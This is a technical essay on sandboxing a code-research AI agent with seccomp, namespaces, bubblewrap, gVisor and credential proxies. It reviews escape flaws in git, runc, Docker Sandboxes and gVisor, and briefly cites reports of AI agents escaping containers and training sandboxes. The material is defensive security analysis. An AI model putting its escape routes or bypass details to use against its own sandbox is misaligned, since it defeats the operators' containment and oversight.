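io_uring is a Linux interface for fast input and output. A program sets up a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, writes requests into the queue, and lets the kernel carry them out. Those requests can include opening a file or creating a socket. Seccomp checks system calls, and these operations don't arrive as separate system calls, so a filter that refuses `socket` never sees a request for a socket in the queue.

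For years the only reliable fix was to block the call that sets up the queue, as the example filter does. Docker blocks all three io_uring calls by default because of flaws that let attackers break out of containers. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, called this choice "rather unfortunate", since it denies io_uring to programs that would use it harmlessly, and proposed separate filters for the queue's operations. Leemhuis noted that these were merged for Linux 7.0.

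The new filters can permit only certain kinds of socket. Child processes inherit them, and any filter added later can only restrict further. Unlike seccomp, they can safely examine some data that the program passed by pointer, because the kernel copies a request's data into its own memory before the filter runs. An operator who runs databases may find this very useful. Ripgrep, fd and git work without io_uring, so for a code-research agent, blocking it is still the easiest option.

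### What happens before the network goes off

The worker needs the network to clone a repository, so the seccomp filter can't block network access until the clone finishes. Nobody can remove a filter once it is installed. If the worker installed this one on itself after the first clone, it could never clone another repository. It therefore has to apply the filter to each tool separately and keep its own network access.

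By the time the first tool starts, git has already processed a lot of untrusted data. It has read the server's list of branches and tags, unpacked a compressed file in which many objects are stored only as differences from other objects, and computed a checksum for each object. When it writes out the worktree, it also follows rules from the repository, such as how to convert line endings. If an attacker exploited a flaw in any of these steps, the compromised process would have a network connection, which the filter denies to the tools.

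Git's developers have fixed several flaws that a hostile repository could trigger during a clone. Most involved submodules, which are other repositories that a project includes by address.

| Year of fix | Kind of flaw | What git failed to check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Git could read a submodule's address as a command option | Whether the address began with a dash | Refuse such addresses |
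| 2023 | An arithmetic error could corrupt memory while git read an attributes file | Whether the number of entries fitted its counter | Correct the arithmetic and limit the file's size |
| 2024 | Git could write a submodule's files into its own administrative directory | Whether a symbolic link stood in the submodule's path | Refuse links in such paths |
| 2025 | Git could check out a submodule to the wrong place | Whether a path stayed the same after git saved it and read it back | Quote the path when saving it |

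Three of the four are confusions between names and objects of the kind Commey describes, in a program that many experts have reviewed over two decades. An operator should keep git up to date. The worker can also leave submodules out, as git does by default, but then it can't answer questions about the code in them.

The worker could also shorten the exposed period. Git can download a repository's history without writing out any files, so the worker could fetch with the network on and create the worktree with it off. nilenso's phrase "network denial after clone" doesn't make clear whether Megasthenes does this. Git also offers partial clones, which download some objects only when a command needs them. Those commands would fail with the network off, so the worker has to fetch everything the tools may read beforehand.

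Cloning a private repository adds a credential to the exposed step, and the guide from nilenso doesn't cover where that credential is kept. Git has to present it to the server, so it must enter the sandbox unless something outside handles authentication. It may also stay there, because git saves the repository's whole address in the clone's configuration file. If the application puts an access token in that address, any tool that can read the file can read the token.

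An operator can limit the damage by issuing a short-lived, read-only token for a single repository and passing it to git for the clone without saving it. A proxy outside the sandbox that adds the token to git's requests would be safer still, because the token would never enter the sandbox, in line with Anthropic's rule.

### Sandlock and decisions at run time

During a clone, the operator wants git to reach only the code host. A seccomp filter can't enforce that, because it receives only a pointer to the destination address and can't read the memory it points to. A supervisor process can. If the filter returns "notify", the kernel pauses the program while the supervisor checks the address, and the supervisor may then tell the kernel to continue. But the kernel then reads the address from the program's memory again, and an attacker may have changed it in the meantime. The manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*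 therefore describes the mechanism as "explicitly not intended" for security policy, and Kerrisk gives the same warning.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a way around this in a sandbox for AI agents on developers' machines. Sandlock gives the kernel every rule it can settle before the program starts. Landlock, which restricts file access, also handles network ports, and a seccomp filter refuses other dangerous calls. Only decisions that depend on what the program does at run time go to the supervisor.

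When a program tries to connect, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks that copy against a list of permitted destinations, and makes the connection itself through a duplicate of the program's socket. The kernel never rereads the address from the program's memory, so changing it there after the copy is made has no effect. Sandlock also looks up permitted host names only once, at the start, so an attacker can't redirect a connection by later changing the address a host name points to.

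Starting a new program is harder, because the supervisor can't do it for another process. If the policy requires checking the command's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them, and refuses the call if it can't freeze them all. Wang and Zheng don't treat the arguments as a security boundary, because an attacker can rename a forbidden program. They use the arguments to detect a change of phase, such as the end of an installation, and withdraw network access from then on. They leave rules about file names to Landlock.

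In their tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, the median of 20 runs on a six-core machine. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command, but that comparison has little bearing on Megasthenes because its container is already running when a tool call arrives. The supervisor also delays each message it handles. A small request and reply between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a difference too small to notice during a clone.

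Sandlock passed all ten checks that Wang and Zheng report, including one that required it to refuse a connection to a host that wasn't on the list of allowed destinations. These were simple requests with a known right answer, so they show that the rules work but not how well Sandlock would resist an attacker. The list also can't stop a compromised git from sending data to the code host, where the attacker may well have an account.

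Megasthenes has little need for a supervisor during searches, because the worker can set the "no sockets" rule in advance. Sandlock's approach would be most useful for the clone. It wouldn't help against a kernel flaw, which Wang and Zheng exclude from their threat model. They recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for running hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

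## How do namespaces decide what a tool can see?

A seccomp filter can't read file names, so it can't keep a compromised ripgrep away from another user's clone. nilenso's third layer does this by using namespaces to change what names refer to. A program refers to almost everything outside its own memory by a name or number, such as a file's path, another process's number or a server's address, and the kernel looks these up in its own records. In *Linux containers in 500 lines of code*, Dixon describes namespaces as a way to group the kernel's objects into sets that only certain processes can access. A process has no name for anything outside its set.

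Containers are built largely from namespaces. Bubblewrap, the small program that nilenso uses for this layer, creates further namespaces inside the worker's container, so each tool sees less than the worker does.

### What each namespace hides

A mount attaches a tree of files at a point in the file system, and each mount namespace has its own list of mounts. If no mount in the list contains the directory `/home/alice`, the kernel returns "no such file" for every request for a file there, whatever the file's permissions.

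A process namespace has its own process numbers, starting from 1. A tool in a new namespace can't stop or inspect the worker, because the worker has no number there. The namespace also protects secrets, which developers often keep in environment variables. For example, nilenso suggests storing the model's API key in one. Linux shows each process's environment variables in a directory called `/proc`, and a process can often read those of other processes run by the same user. The tool needs a fresh `/proc` to prevent this, since the old one would still show the processes outside.

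A network namespace has its own network interfaces, addresses and ports. A new one contains only a loopback interface, through which programs in the same namespace can talk to each other. nilenso credits seccomp with cutting off the network in one place and bubblewrap in another, perhaps because a tool can have both. If the seccomp filter missed some way to create a socket, the new socket would still have no outside network to connect to. Neither mechanism closes a connection that the tool inherited, because a socket stays in the namespace where it was created.

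An IPC namespace isolates inter-process communication objects, such as shared memory segments and message queues, which programs can find by a key instead of a path. A tool in a new namespace can't use those keys to find objects that belong to programs outside it.

A user namespace can also give a process administrator rights. The process is user 0, the administrator, inside the namespace, while the kernel treats it as an ordinary user outside. Its administrator rights cover only what belongs to the namespace, such as its own mounts and private network. Processes inside can't refer to outside users who have no number in the namespace, and those users' files appear to belong to "nobody".

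nilenso lists separate process, network and mount namespaces for the tools. Bubblewrap also needs a user namespace unless the worker runs it as root.

### How bubblewrap builds a view

Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the manual page for bubblewrap, describes how the program starts from nothing. It creates a mount namespace whose root is an empty, temporary file system that the host can't see. Then it adds whatever the caller has listed, in that order. Most entries are bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear in a second place without copying it. For a search of one repository, the finished view could be as small as this:

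```
/usr      search programs and their libraries    read-only
/repo     the worktree                           read-only
/tmp      empty, with a size limit               writable
/proc     only the processes in this view
/dev      a few basic devices
```

Bubblewrap then starts the tool, by default without administrative privileges. It can also load a seccomp filter, such as the one that refuses sockets. When the last process in the view exits, the kernel deletes the temporary root, so nothing written to this `/tmp` survives until the next search. One option kills any processes still in the view when bubblewrap exits, which deals with the leftover processes that worried Commey.

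Git needs to see the repository's git directory as well as the checked-out files, because it reads the project's history from that directory. The same directory holds the configuration file, where an access token may remain after cloning. Ripgrep and fd don't need the directory, so a well-designed worker would hide it from them. nilenso's documentation mentions read-only bind mounts but doesn't list them for each tool.

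That list matters more than the choice of bubblewrap. Bubblewrap's developers say in the README that Debian distributes that the protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap", so the program that calls bubblewrap has to supply the security model.

### One file search in three places

Suppose the worker has cloned one repository for Alice and another for Bob. Alice asks a question, the worker's path check fails, and fd lists every file it can reach from the top of the file tree. The files it can reach depend on where it runs.

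| Files | Directly on the host | In a plain container | In a view with one worktree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's worktree | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| fd and its libraries | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Bob's clone | Visible | Visible | Absent |
| The worker's code and settings | Visible | Visible | Absent |
| The operator's SSH keys | Visible | Absent | Absent |
| The application's file of passwords | Visible | Absent | Absent |

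The first column assumes that everything runs under the operator's account, and the second assumes that nobody has mounted the operator's files into the container. The plain container protects the host's secrets but doesn't protect Bob, because the worker needs both clones and fd can see every file the worker can. nilenso cites the need for tighter control over visible files as one reason plain Docker wasn't enough.

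Keeping Bob's clone out of the tool's view is safer than having the worker refuse any path that leads to it. Such a check has to recognise every path to the clone, and it can't restrain a compromised process. If the clone is absent, no check is needed. Even a symbolic link from Alice's repository to Bob's fails, because the kernel resolves it inside the view, where Bob's clone doesn't exist. The same limits apply to any program the tool starts.

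A list of forbidden files also goes out of date, like a list of forbidden system calls. A tool that inherits an open handle to a directory outside its view can still open files there, so the worker has to close such handles as well as its connections.

Hiding files is particularly important for a code-research agent because cutting off the network doesn't keep file contents in the sandbox. The tool's output still goes to the model and may end up in the answer. If fd or ripgrep can read Bob's code, Alice may receive it without any tool opening a connection.

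### Keeping credentials out of the view

Credentials need even more care than other files, because a thief can use a stolen one from anywhere until somebody revokes it. Hiding the files that contain them isn't enough, since credentials can also be in environment variables, which a program inherits from the program that started it. No namespace removes these variables. nilenso's instructions put the worker's secret token in one, so each tool gets a copy unless the worker removes it. Bubblewrap has an option that clears almost all environment variables.

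Cloning a private GitHub repository requires a token, but the token can stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code does this. Git runs inside the sandbox and uses a limited-scope credential to log in to a proxy outside it. The proxy checks the credential and the requested operation, for example by confirming that a push goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. An attacker who took over git could misuse the proxy within those limits but couldn't steal the token.

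wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* describes a similar arrangement in a sandbox kit from Cloudflare, where a proxy outside holds the credentials and the sandbox has only short-lived tokens. A proxy for Megasthenes could be stricter than Anthropic's because the worker never needs to push. It could allow downloads from one repository and refuse everything else.

### The wider view in Claude Code

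Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux, but it lets a tool see much more of the filesystem. Under the defaults Anthropic documented as of May 2026, a sandboxed command can read the entire computer except certain denied directories. It can write only in the current working directory and its subdirectories. It can connect only to approved internet domains, through a proxy outside the sandbox.

pkgstats' *pi sandbox*, the description of an add-on that uses Anthropic's sandbox software with another coding agent, explains how the software builds such a view. It mounts the whole file system read-only, covers the denied paths with something empty, and mounts any permitted exceptions back on top.

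The wide view makes sense for a coding agent because it runs compilers, package managers and tests that need files from all over the machine. If they could see only the project, many of them would break, and users might well turn the sandbox off. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

A misled Claude Code can read an SSH key unless the user has denied access to it. Only the network restriction then keeps the key from the attacker. Anthropic says file and network isolation depend on each other, because a compromised agent could send out the keys if the network were unrestricted, or change the system to gain network access if files were unrestricted. It also warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. The proxy relies on the host name a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

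Users can get closer to the view in Megasthenes by denying access to their home directory and allowing only the project inside it. But these settings apply only to shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead.

The two products also have different needs when the sandbox fails to start. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, though a setting turns this into an error. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside the sandbox with the user's permission. This behavior is defensible when a developer is watching. A worker that handles strangers' code for many users should refuse to run a tool if it can't build the view.

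### Mounts and sockets that expose too much

The simplest way to make a namespace ineffective is to let the tool see too much. gVisor's command for quickly trying out its sandbox gives the sandboxed program read-only access to the host's entire file system by default. gVisor's own kernel still handles the program's system calls, but this doesn't stop an attacker from reading a key. For security tests, gVisor's developers recommend running gVisor through Docker, where the configuration specifies every mount.

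Writable mounts are even riskier, because programs outside the sandbox may trust the files in them. Anthropic warns against giving sandboxed commands write access to directories of installed programs or to the files that a shell runs at startup. An attacker could change one of these files and wait for somebody to use it outside the sandbox. Read-only mounts in Megasthenes also prevent a compromised tool from changing the code or git settings that the next question depends on. Operators need to check the result, because bubblewrap can make an existing mount read-only without affecting the mounts beneath it.

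Some files in a tool's view connect to programs outside it. Many Linux services, including Docker, listen on Unix sockets, which appear in the file tree. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the host. A read-only mount doesn't help, because a program can send requests through the socket without changing the file. A filter that refuses new sockets keeps the tools from connecting, but the worker needs sockets, so an operator should never mount Docker's socket in the worker's container.

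A shared terminal can cause similar trouble. The bubblewrap manual warns that a sandboxed program may be able to enter commands in the terminal that launched it, and those commands would run outside the sandbox. Giving the sandbox its own terminal session prevents this, as does using seccomp to block the request involved.

### Mistakes by the program that builds the container

A view also depends on the program that sets it up, which usually has more power than the processes it confines. By default, Docker, Podman and Kubernetes create containers with a program called runc. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) describes three flaws in runc that researchers disclosed in November 2025 and that allowed complete escapes from a container. Developers have since fixed two related mistakes, one in runc and one in Docker Sandboxes, a separate product that runs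 agents in virtual machines.

| Date | Program | What it failed to check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | runc | Whether the "null device" it used to cover sensitive kernel files was the real one | Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| November 2025 | runc | Whether the device it mounted as the container's console was really a terminal | The same versions |
| November 2025 | runc | Whether it was writing a security label to the right kernel file | The same versions |
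| June 2026 | runc | Whether the device directory in a container image was a symbolic link | Versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3, which use open directory handles instead of path names |
| September 2026 | Docker Sandboxes on macOS | Whether a stored path still led to the shared folder | Version 0.42.0 |

All five flaws are confusions between names and objects, this time in the software meant to provide the isolation. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces the flaw in security labels to an incomplete fix for a flaw from 2019. That fix made runc check that it was writing to a file provided by the kernel, but not that it was the right file. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, says the maintainers knew such an attack was possible and were working on a broader defence when the report arrived. They then audited every write operation in runc and found no other problematic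 ones.

The flaw of June 2026 let an attacker delete only files with one particular name or create a few fixed links, so Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, rated it only 3.3 out of 10. Docker users were safe because Docker puts a read-only layer over the image, but users of Podman and containerd were exposed. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) gives the flaw in Docker Sandboxes a much higher score of 9.4, because a program in the virtual machine could read and change files on the host. A virtual machine's isolation therefore also depends on the software that shares a folder with it.

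The runc flaws matter less for Megasthenes than their severity suggests. An attacker can exploit the three from November only when a container is started with custom mounts, for instance from a malicious image or build file. The worker only reads a stranger's repository and has no reason to build a container from it. nilenso's instructions also install runsc, gVisor's own program for running containers. The risk is greater for an operator who builds strangers' projects on the same machine.

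Sarai recommends user namespaces to mitigate two of the November flaws, provided that the container's administrator isn't the host's administrator. Ordinary file permissions then stop the container from writing to the sensitive kernel files. For the flaw in security labels, Sarai advises running runc itself without root privileges. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security flaws.

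### One kernel behind every view

Even if namespaces hide everything the tool shouldn't see, the tool still makes system calls to the kernel that enforces those limits. gVisor's developers describe a program confined only by such kernel features as "only one system call away from host compromise". A seccomp filter can block some system calls, but it must still allow the ones the search tools need, which are quite a few.

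Copy Fail is the flaw that led Docker to change its seccomp profile. According to CERT-EU, it affected every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built between 2017 and the release of the patch. A read-only mount would have offered little protection, because an attacker didn't need permission to write to a file.

### The dispute over user namespaces

Rearranging mounts normally requires root privileges. SteamOS's *Bubblewrap*, an older copy of the project's README, warns that ordinary users who can run tools such as Docker can easily become root on the host. User namespaces avoid the need for root on the host by giving a user administrator rights that apply only inside the namespace, which are enough to build a sandbox. Without this feature, bubblewrap has to run as root. Debian notes that some systems used to install it that way, but then any bug in bubblewrap is in a program with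 full power over the machine.

These limited administrator rights let a process mount file systems and configure networks inside its namespace, which exposes a lot of kernel code that ordinary users previously couldn't reach. Dixon reports that user namespaces have exposed many flaws that let users gain root privileges. *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) describes a 13-year-old flaw in the kernel's networking code that an ordinary user could exploit without the right to administer the host's network. User namespaces probably matter here too, since they grant the right to administer a private network.

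Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different programs. A search tool is safer inside a user namespace, but the host is less safe if every program can create one. Once Bubblewrap has built the view, it can prevent the tool from creating more user namespaces, but it can't prevent other programs on the host from doing so.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and Debian Jessie did not offer user namespaces to ordinary users, while Fedora enabled them early, according to trackr.live's *Ubuntu’s userns Mediation Is a Tripwire, Not a Wall*. Debian later enabled them too. In April 2024, a user named Philippe Cerfon complained on a security mailing list that Debian had not acted on a request to disable them again. Obenour (2024), in *Linux*, objected to disabling them on desktop systems.

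Ubuntu's kernel can turn off user namespaces for all ordinary users, but Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* calls this an emergency measure because it breaks desktop environments, container software and Flatpak, a system for installing sandboxed applications. Since version 23.10, Ubuntu has offered a compromise, using AppArmor to restrict user namespaces program by program. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, argues that an exploit generally targets one application, so there is no need to disable user namespaces for the rest.

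In 2025, the security company Qualys disclosed three ways around the restriction. In one, an unrestricted program could start another program that was allowed to create user namespaces, then use that program's permission. Ubuntu replied that these were not vulnerabilities, since an attacker who gets past the restriction has only the access that most distributions allow by default. It also published extra settings to counter two of the three bypasses. Ubuntu's argument is fair, but an operator shouldn't rely on the restriction to contain a process that can start arbitrary programs.

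On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default AppArmor policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so Anthropic tells Claude Code users to add an exception for bubblewrap. A user who skips this step and overlooks the warning will run commands without a sandbox.

Bubblewrap is also difficult to run inside an ordinary Docker container, because Docker normally blocks new namespaces there. Anthropic offers a mode that works without them but warns that it "considerably weakens security". Megasthenes also runs bubblewrap inside a container, but gVisor implements namespaces in its own kernel, so the host's kernel doesn't have to create the tools' namespaces.

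## How does gVisor put a second kernel in front of the host?

Seccomp and namespaces both fail if a compromised tool can exploit a flaw in the kernel that enforces them. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), one such flaw, Copy Fail, already had a working exploit in circulation and let attackers become root in cloud environments, including on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines.

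nilenso's fourth layer, gVisor, is an ordinary program that acts as the kernel for everything in the worker's container. Its main part, the Sentry, has its own versions of Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and network code. It never passes a program's system call on to the host. If it needs something from the host's kernel, it makes a call of its own.

A program in the sandbox therefore can't use a kernel feature unless gVisor's developers have reimplemented it, and they deliberately leave out many specialised ones. This seldom affects ordinary tools. Tencent engineers run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. They wrote on gVisor's blog in April 2026 that compatibility problems had affected about 1.7% of their test cases, and that they had resolved those problems.

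### Three system calls

If fd calls `getpid` to get its own process number, the Sentry looks up the number in its own table of the sandbox's processes and returns it. The host's kernel receives no corresponding call.

The worker then reads fd's list of files through a pipe, a channel that carries one program's output to another. Both programs are in the sandbox, so the Sentry can move the data itself. If fd hasn't written anything yet, the worker has to wait. The Sentry may then call the host's `futex`, which puts a thread to sleep until another thread wakes it, but it doesn't pass the worker's read to the host.

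Finally, ripgrep calls `read` on a source file stored on the host. This time the Sentry may have to make its own `read` call to the host. It works out which file ripgrep has open and makes the call with its own arguments, rather than passing on ripgrep's. gVisor's *Security Model*, the documentation page on its threat model, acknowledges that programs can still affect the host indirectly in this way.

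A single call in the sandbox can also lead to several calls on the host. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) explains that the Sentry calls `futex` many times just to coordinate its own work.

### How the Sentry intercepts a call

When a program makes a system call, the processor normally switches to the host's kernel, so gVisor needs a way to divert the call. It supports two methods, called platforms.

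The default platform, Systrap, uses seccomp to intercept system calls rather than filter them. Besides allowing or refusing a call, a seccomp filter can return "trap", which makes the kernel skip the call and send a signal to the thread that made it. A small function that gVisor has placed in the program's process receives the signal and writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry, which then handles the call (Bogomolov, 2023, *Releasing Systrap*).

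Signals are slow, so Systrap has a shortcut on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. Programs usually make system calls with the same two instructions, which take up seven bytes. When Systrap finds this pattern, it can replace the instructions with a jump to code that contacts the Sentry directly. An attacker could avoid the jump by making a system call some other way, but the filter would still catch that call.

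The other platform uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The Sentry then acts as the kernel of a virtual machine and receives the program's system calls from the processor, although gVisor doesn't emulate any hardware. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines, and Systrap inside a virtual machine or on hardware without virtualization support. Systrap became the default in 2023, and gVisor's developers no longer support the previous default, which used Linux's debugging interface, `ptrace`. Systrap and KVM should look the same to an administrator, but they depend on different parts of the host's kernel, so a flaw in one of those parts might affect only one platform.

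On either platform, the host's kernel never completes the program's original call, so an attacker can't use the gap that makes seccomp's "notify" action unsafe for security policy. gVisor closes this gap for every system call, whereas Sandlock closes it for network connections.

### Files, the Gofer and directfs

gVisor's developers assume that an attacker may take over the Sentry, because it runs so close to the untrusted program. At Google, where gVisor began, this made file access difficult. Many files were on remote systems that required credentials, and Google didn't want to put those credentials within an attacker's reach. Its engineers therefore added the Gofer, a separate and slightly more trusted process outside the sandbox that fetches files for the Sentry.

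The open-source release of gVisor kept this design, with one Gofer for each container. The Sentry sent the Gofer a message for every file operation. This was slow, but it allowed a seccomp filter to block the Sentry from opening any file on the host.

Since 2023, gVisor has used a faster method called directfs by default (gVisor, 2023). The Gofer still assembles the container's file tree, but then passes the Sentry an open handle to each mount. The Sentry uses these handles to open files itself, so its filter must permit `openat`, which opens a file relative to a directory.

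Several restrictions limit the Sentry to the container's files. It runs in an empty file tree, and only the Gofer can give it handles to the container's mounts. The filter also requires every `openat` call to include the option that refuses symbolic links, much as Commey's system does when opening files. Even a compromised Sentry shouldn't be able to leave the container's directory or follow a link to the operator's SSH keys.

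The developers' conclusion that directfs improves speed "without compromising security" is slightly overstated. They explain that gVisor now depends less on its system-call filter and more on Linux's file isolation. They also had to give the Sentry the Gofer's privileges, including the power to override ordinary file permissions. A compromised Sentry can therefore use more of the host's file-handling code than it could before.

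The security documentation is partly out of date. One passage says the Sentry may not open new files, while another makes an exception for directfs, which is now the default. An operator who prefers the narrower interface can turn directfs off, but that would slow down searches, which open many files.

gVisor can also put a temporary writable layer over the container's files, as gVisor's *Filesystem* explains. The worker's changes then go into that layer and leave the files underneath as they were.

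### A separate network stack

During a clone, git tries to connect to the code host. The Sentry handles this with Netstack, its own network stack, which tracks the connection and assembles the packets. According to gVisor's *Networking Guide*, the Sentry starts with a single socket that sends and receives finished packets, and all outside traffic passes through it. The Sentry can't open any other network sockets on the host. The host's kernel has to forward git's packets, but git never uses the host's much larger interface for creating and configuring connections.

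*gVisor Networking Security* (Gudger, 2020) compares Linux's network code with Netstack, gVisor's own network stack. The Linux code had about 1.1 million lines, several times as many as the whole of gVisor, and offered over 150 options for the most common kinds of socket. Netstack supported 34 options and needed at most three host system calls to read and write packets.

An operator can switch to host networking, in which the Sentry uses the host's network stack instead of Netstack. In 2020 this gave the Sentry access to 15 more host system calls, including some that create new file descriptors, the handles through which a program uses files and sockets. Gudger strongly advised against host networking unless Netstack wouldn't work at all.

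Mitsionis (2025), in *Gvisor and network=host*, described a group of containers that could reach GitHub only with host networking, and asked whether using it gave up all of gVisor's protection. Perot, one of gVisor's developers, replied that it didn't, because the Sentry would still handle files and all other system calls outside networking. With host networking, though, a program in the sandbox could exploit a Linux flaw through the exposed network calls. Perot added that the default network mode should reach outside services, and that it was a bug if it didn't.

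Megasthenes operators could easily face the same choice, since the worker has to reach a code host. gVisor's *Production guide* suggests host networking for applications that are "semi-trusted" and need the fastest possible network. A worker that unpacks strangers' repositories doesn't fit that description. An operator whose clones fail would do better to fix the container's network settings than to switch to host networking.

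gVisor's *Networking* also describes an experimental option that would suit the worker better. The Sentry sends its packets to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy decides what to forward. An operator could use this to limit the worker to approved code hosts even if an attacker had taken over the worker. But the proxy covers only the container's main network interface, and traffic on any other interface bypasses it.

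### What confines the Sentry

An attacker who takes over the Sentry is still inside a second sandbox, built from the Linux features that the previous layers use. When it starts, the Sentry installs a seccomp filter on itself that allows only listed system calls and checks the arguments of some of them. The filter blocks `exec`, which runs a new program, and normally `connect`, which opens a network connection. Git can still use both inside the sandbox because the Sentry implements them in its own code.

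The Sentry also has its own mount and user namespaces and very few administrative privileges. Setting this up normally requires root on the host, but gVisor gives up root privileges before any untrusted code runs.

The Sentry's filter is easier to write than Docker's default profile because gVisor's developers have to allow only the calls that the Sentry itself makes, so the same filter works for both a search tool and a database.

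However, the filter depends on gVisor's settings. Perot lists host networking, profiling and access to graphics processors among the features that require a looser filter. Other settings affect what programs can ask the Sentry to do. For example, raw sockets let a program construct its own packets, and gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that an administrator has to enable them even for a container that already has the usual Linux permission. The worker needs none of these features.

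### Does an escape need two flaws?

gVisor's developers argue that an attacker has to break both the Sentry and the host's kernel to escape. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. The Sentry and Linux share no code, so a flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the other.
2. The developers wrote the Sentry in Go, a memory-safe language, which rules out most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C.
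3. The Sentry can make only a small set of host system calls, so an attacker who controls it still has little to work with.

gVisor's published flaws provide a test. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a page that collects security advisories, lists nine up to October 2026. The table leaves out one from 2018 that could only crash gVisor and one from 2025 in its start-up program, and combines two related network flaws.

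| Published | Where | Kind of flaw | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | The Sentry's seccomp filter | It permitted a call that renames files | A program in the sandbox could rename files on the host | Version of 23 August 2018 |
| November 2018 | Shared memory in the Sentry | It miscounted how many users a piece of memory had | An attacker could overwrite memory in root's processes, but not escape | Version of 1 November 2018 |
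| May 2024 | Mounts in the Sentry | It miscounted how many users a mount had | An attacker with root in the sandbox could crash it | An update to the source code |
| January 2025 | Netstack | It generated identifiers with weak algorithms | An outsider could predict port numbers and learn a local address | Patches from Google |
| September 2026 | The Gofer | It opened a device file from the container's image as the host's real device | An attacker who controlled the image could run code as root on the host | An update to the source code |
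| October 2026 | File systems in the Sentry | It released the same memory twice | A program in the sandbox could run code in the Sentry | Release 20260831.0 |

The list understates the number of flaws in the Sentry. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the project generally requests an official vulnerability number only for a flaw that crosses the sandbox's boundary. A flaw that gave an attacker control of only the Sentry might never appear on the list. The absence of entries between 2019 and 2023 is therefore only weak evidence that the Sentry was sound in those years.

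#### Independent code

The first premise has held up well. In 2020, researchers disclosed an overflow in Linux's packet socket code. gVisor also supports packet sockets, but its developers had written their own code, which didn't have the flaw. An attacker inside gVisor probably couldn't have exploited Copy Fail either, because the exploit needed a cryptography socket from the host's kernel, and the Sentry can't create host sockets by default.

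Independently written code also brings its own mistakes. At a security conference in 2025, Kaplan, Even and Klein presented a study of Netstack, the network stack used by both gVisor and Google's Fuchsia operating system. Netstack chooses several values that should be hard to guess, such as the port number for a new connection and the number from which a TCP connection starts counting its data. Because it used weak algorithms, the researchers could recover the secret values from which it generated these numbers and predict future ones.

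The researchers used this mainly to track Fuchsia devices across websites and networks. Klein's report to Google, *Vulnerabilities in the algorithms used by Fuchsia/gVisor*, listed other possible effects, including forged packets and false answers to DNS lookups. A false answer might send git to the wrong server during a clone, although over HTTPS git should reject that server's certificate. Google fixed the flaws.

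*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites this study to argue that existing sandboxes, including gVisor, are not sufficient for AI agents. The study gives that argument little support, because predicting a port number doesn't let anyone run code in the Sentry or read a file on the host. *Airlock*'s introduction has stronger evidence from agents that escaped containers, virtual machines and OpenAI's training sandboxes, but it attributes none of those escapes to gVisor.

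The Sentry also keeps growing. In September 2026 its developers announced that gVisor could run systemd, after they added several major kernel interfaces to support it. Each addition lets more programs run in gVisor, but it also gives an attacker more code to check for flaws, and a search tool doesn't benefit from it.

#### Go's memory safety

Go allows some operations that bypass its safety checks. gVisor's developers confine these to files with "unsafe" in their names so that reviewers can find them. They also keep C code out of the Sentry and continuously test the Sentry with random inputs.

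Even so, the October 2026 flaw was a use-after-free, a memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Go prevents this for its own objects. But the Sentry, like any kernel, also has to give memory to the programs it runs and take it back, and Go can't detect mistakes in the Sentry's records of that memory. The two counting errors in the table came from similar bookkeeping. Go therefore greatly reduces the largest class of vulnerabilities in an ordinary kernel, although gVisor's introduction to its security says that Go eliminates it.

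Memory safety also does nothing about errors of logic, such as Netstack's weak algorithms or the wrong entry in the 2018 filter.

#### The interface to the host

The October flaw shows why gVisor has a second layer. It let an attacker with ordinary privileges in a container run code in the Sentry, which defeated the first layer. According to the advisory, seccomp and namespaces still confined the Sentry, so the attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the host.

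An attacker can also escape through the Gofer, which runs outside the sandbox. In the September flaw, the Gofer gave the container access to a real device on the host, so the attacker didn't need to take over the Sentry. The two-flaw argument covers only the Sentry and the host's kernel, and omits the Gofer. gVisor's own policy makes a weaker claim, that an escape "usually" requires several exploits.

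The flaw is unlikely to affect Megasthenes. To exploit it, an attacker had to supply the container's image, and the host had to have an optional Linux feature called CUSE enabled. In Megasthenes, the operator chooses the worker's image. A stranger supplies only a repository, and git can't store device files.

Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in gVisor* (2018) describes an older problem between the Sentry and the Gofer. The Sentry's record of file names could stop matching the files on the host, which let a container overwrite host files. This flaw also confused names with objects. Together with the 2018 filter error and the 2026 Gofer flaw, it makes three published cases in which a sandboxed program could affect the host directly, and all three involved files. An operator therefore has good reason to mount as few host directories as possible, ideally none, since the worker can keep its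 clones in the container.

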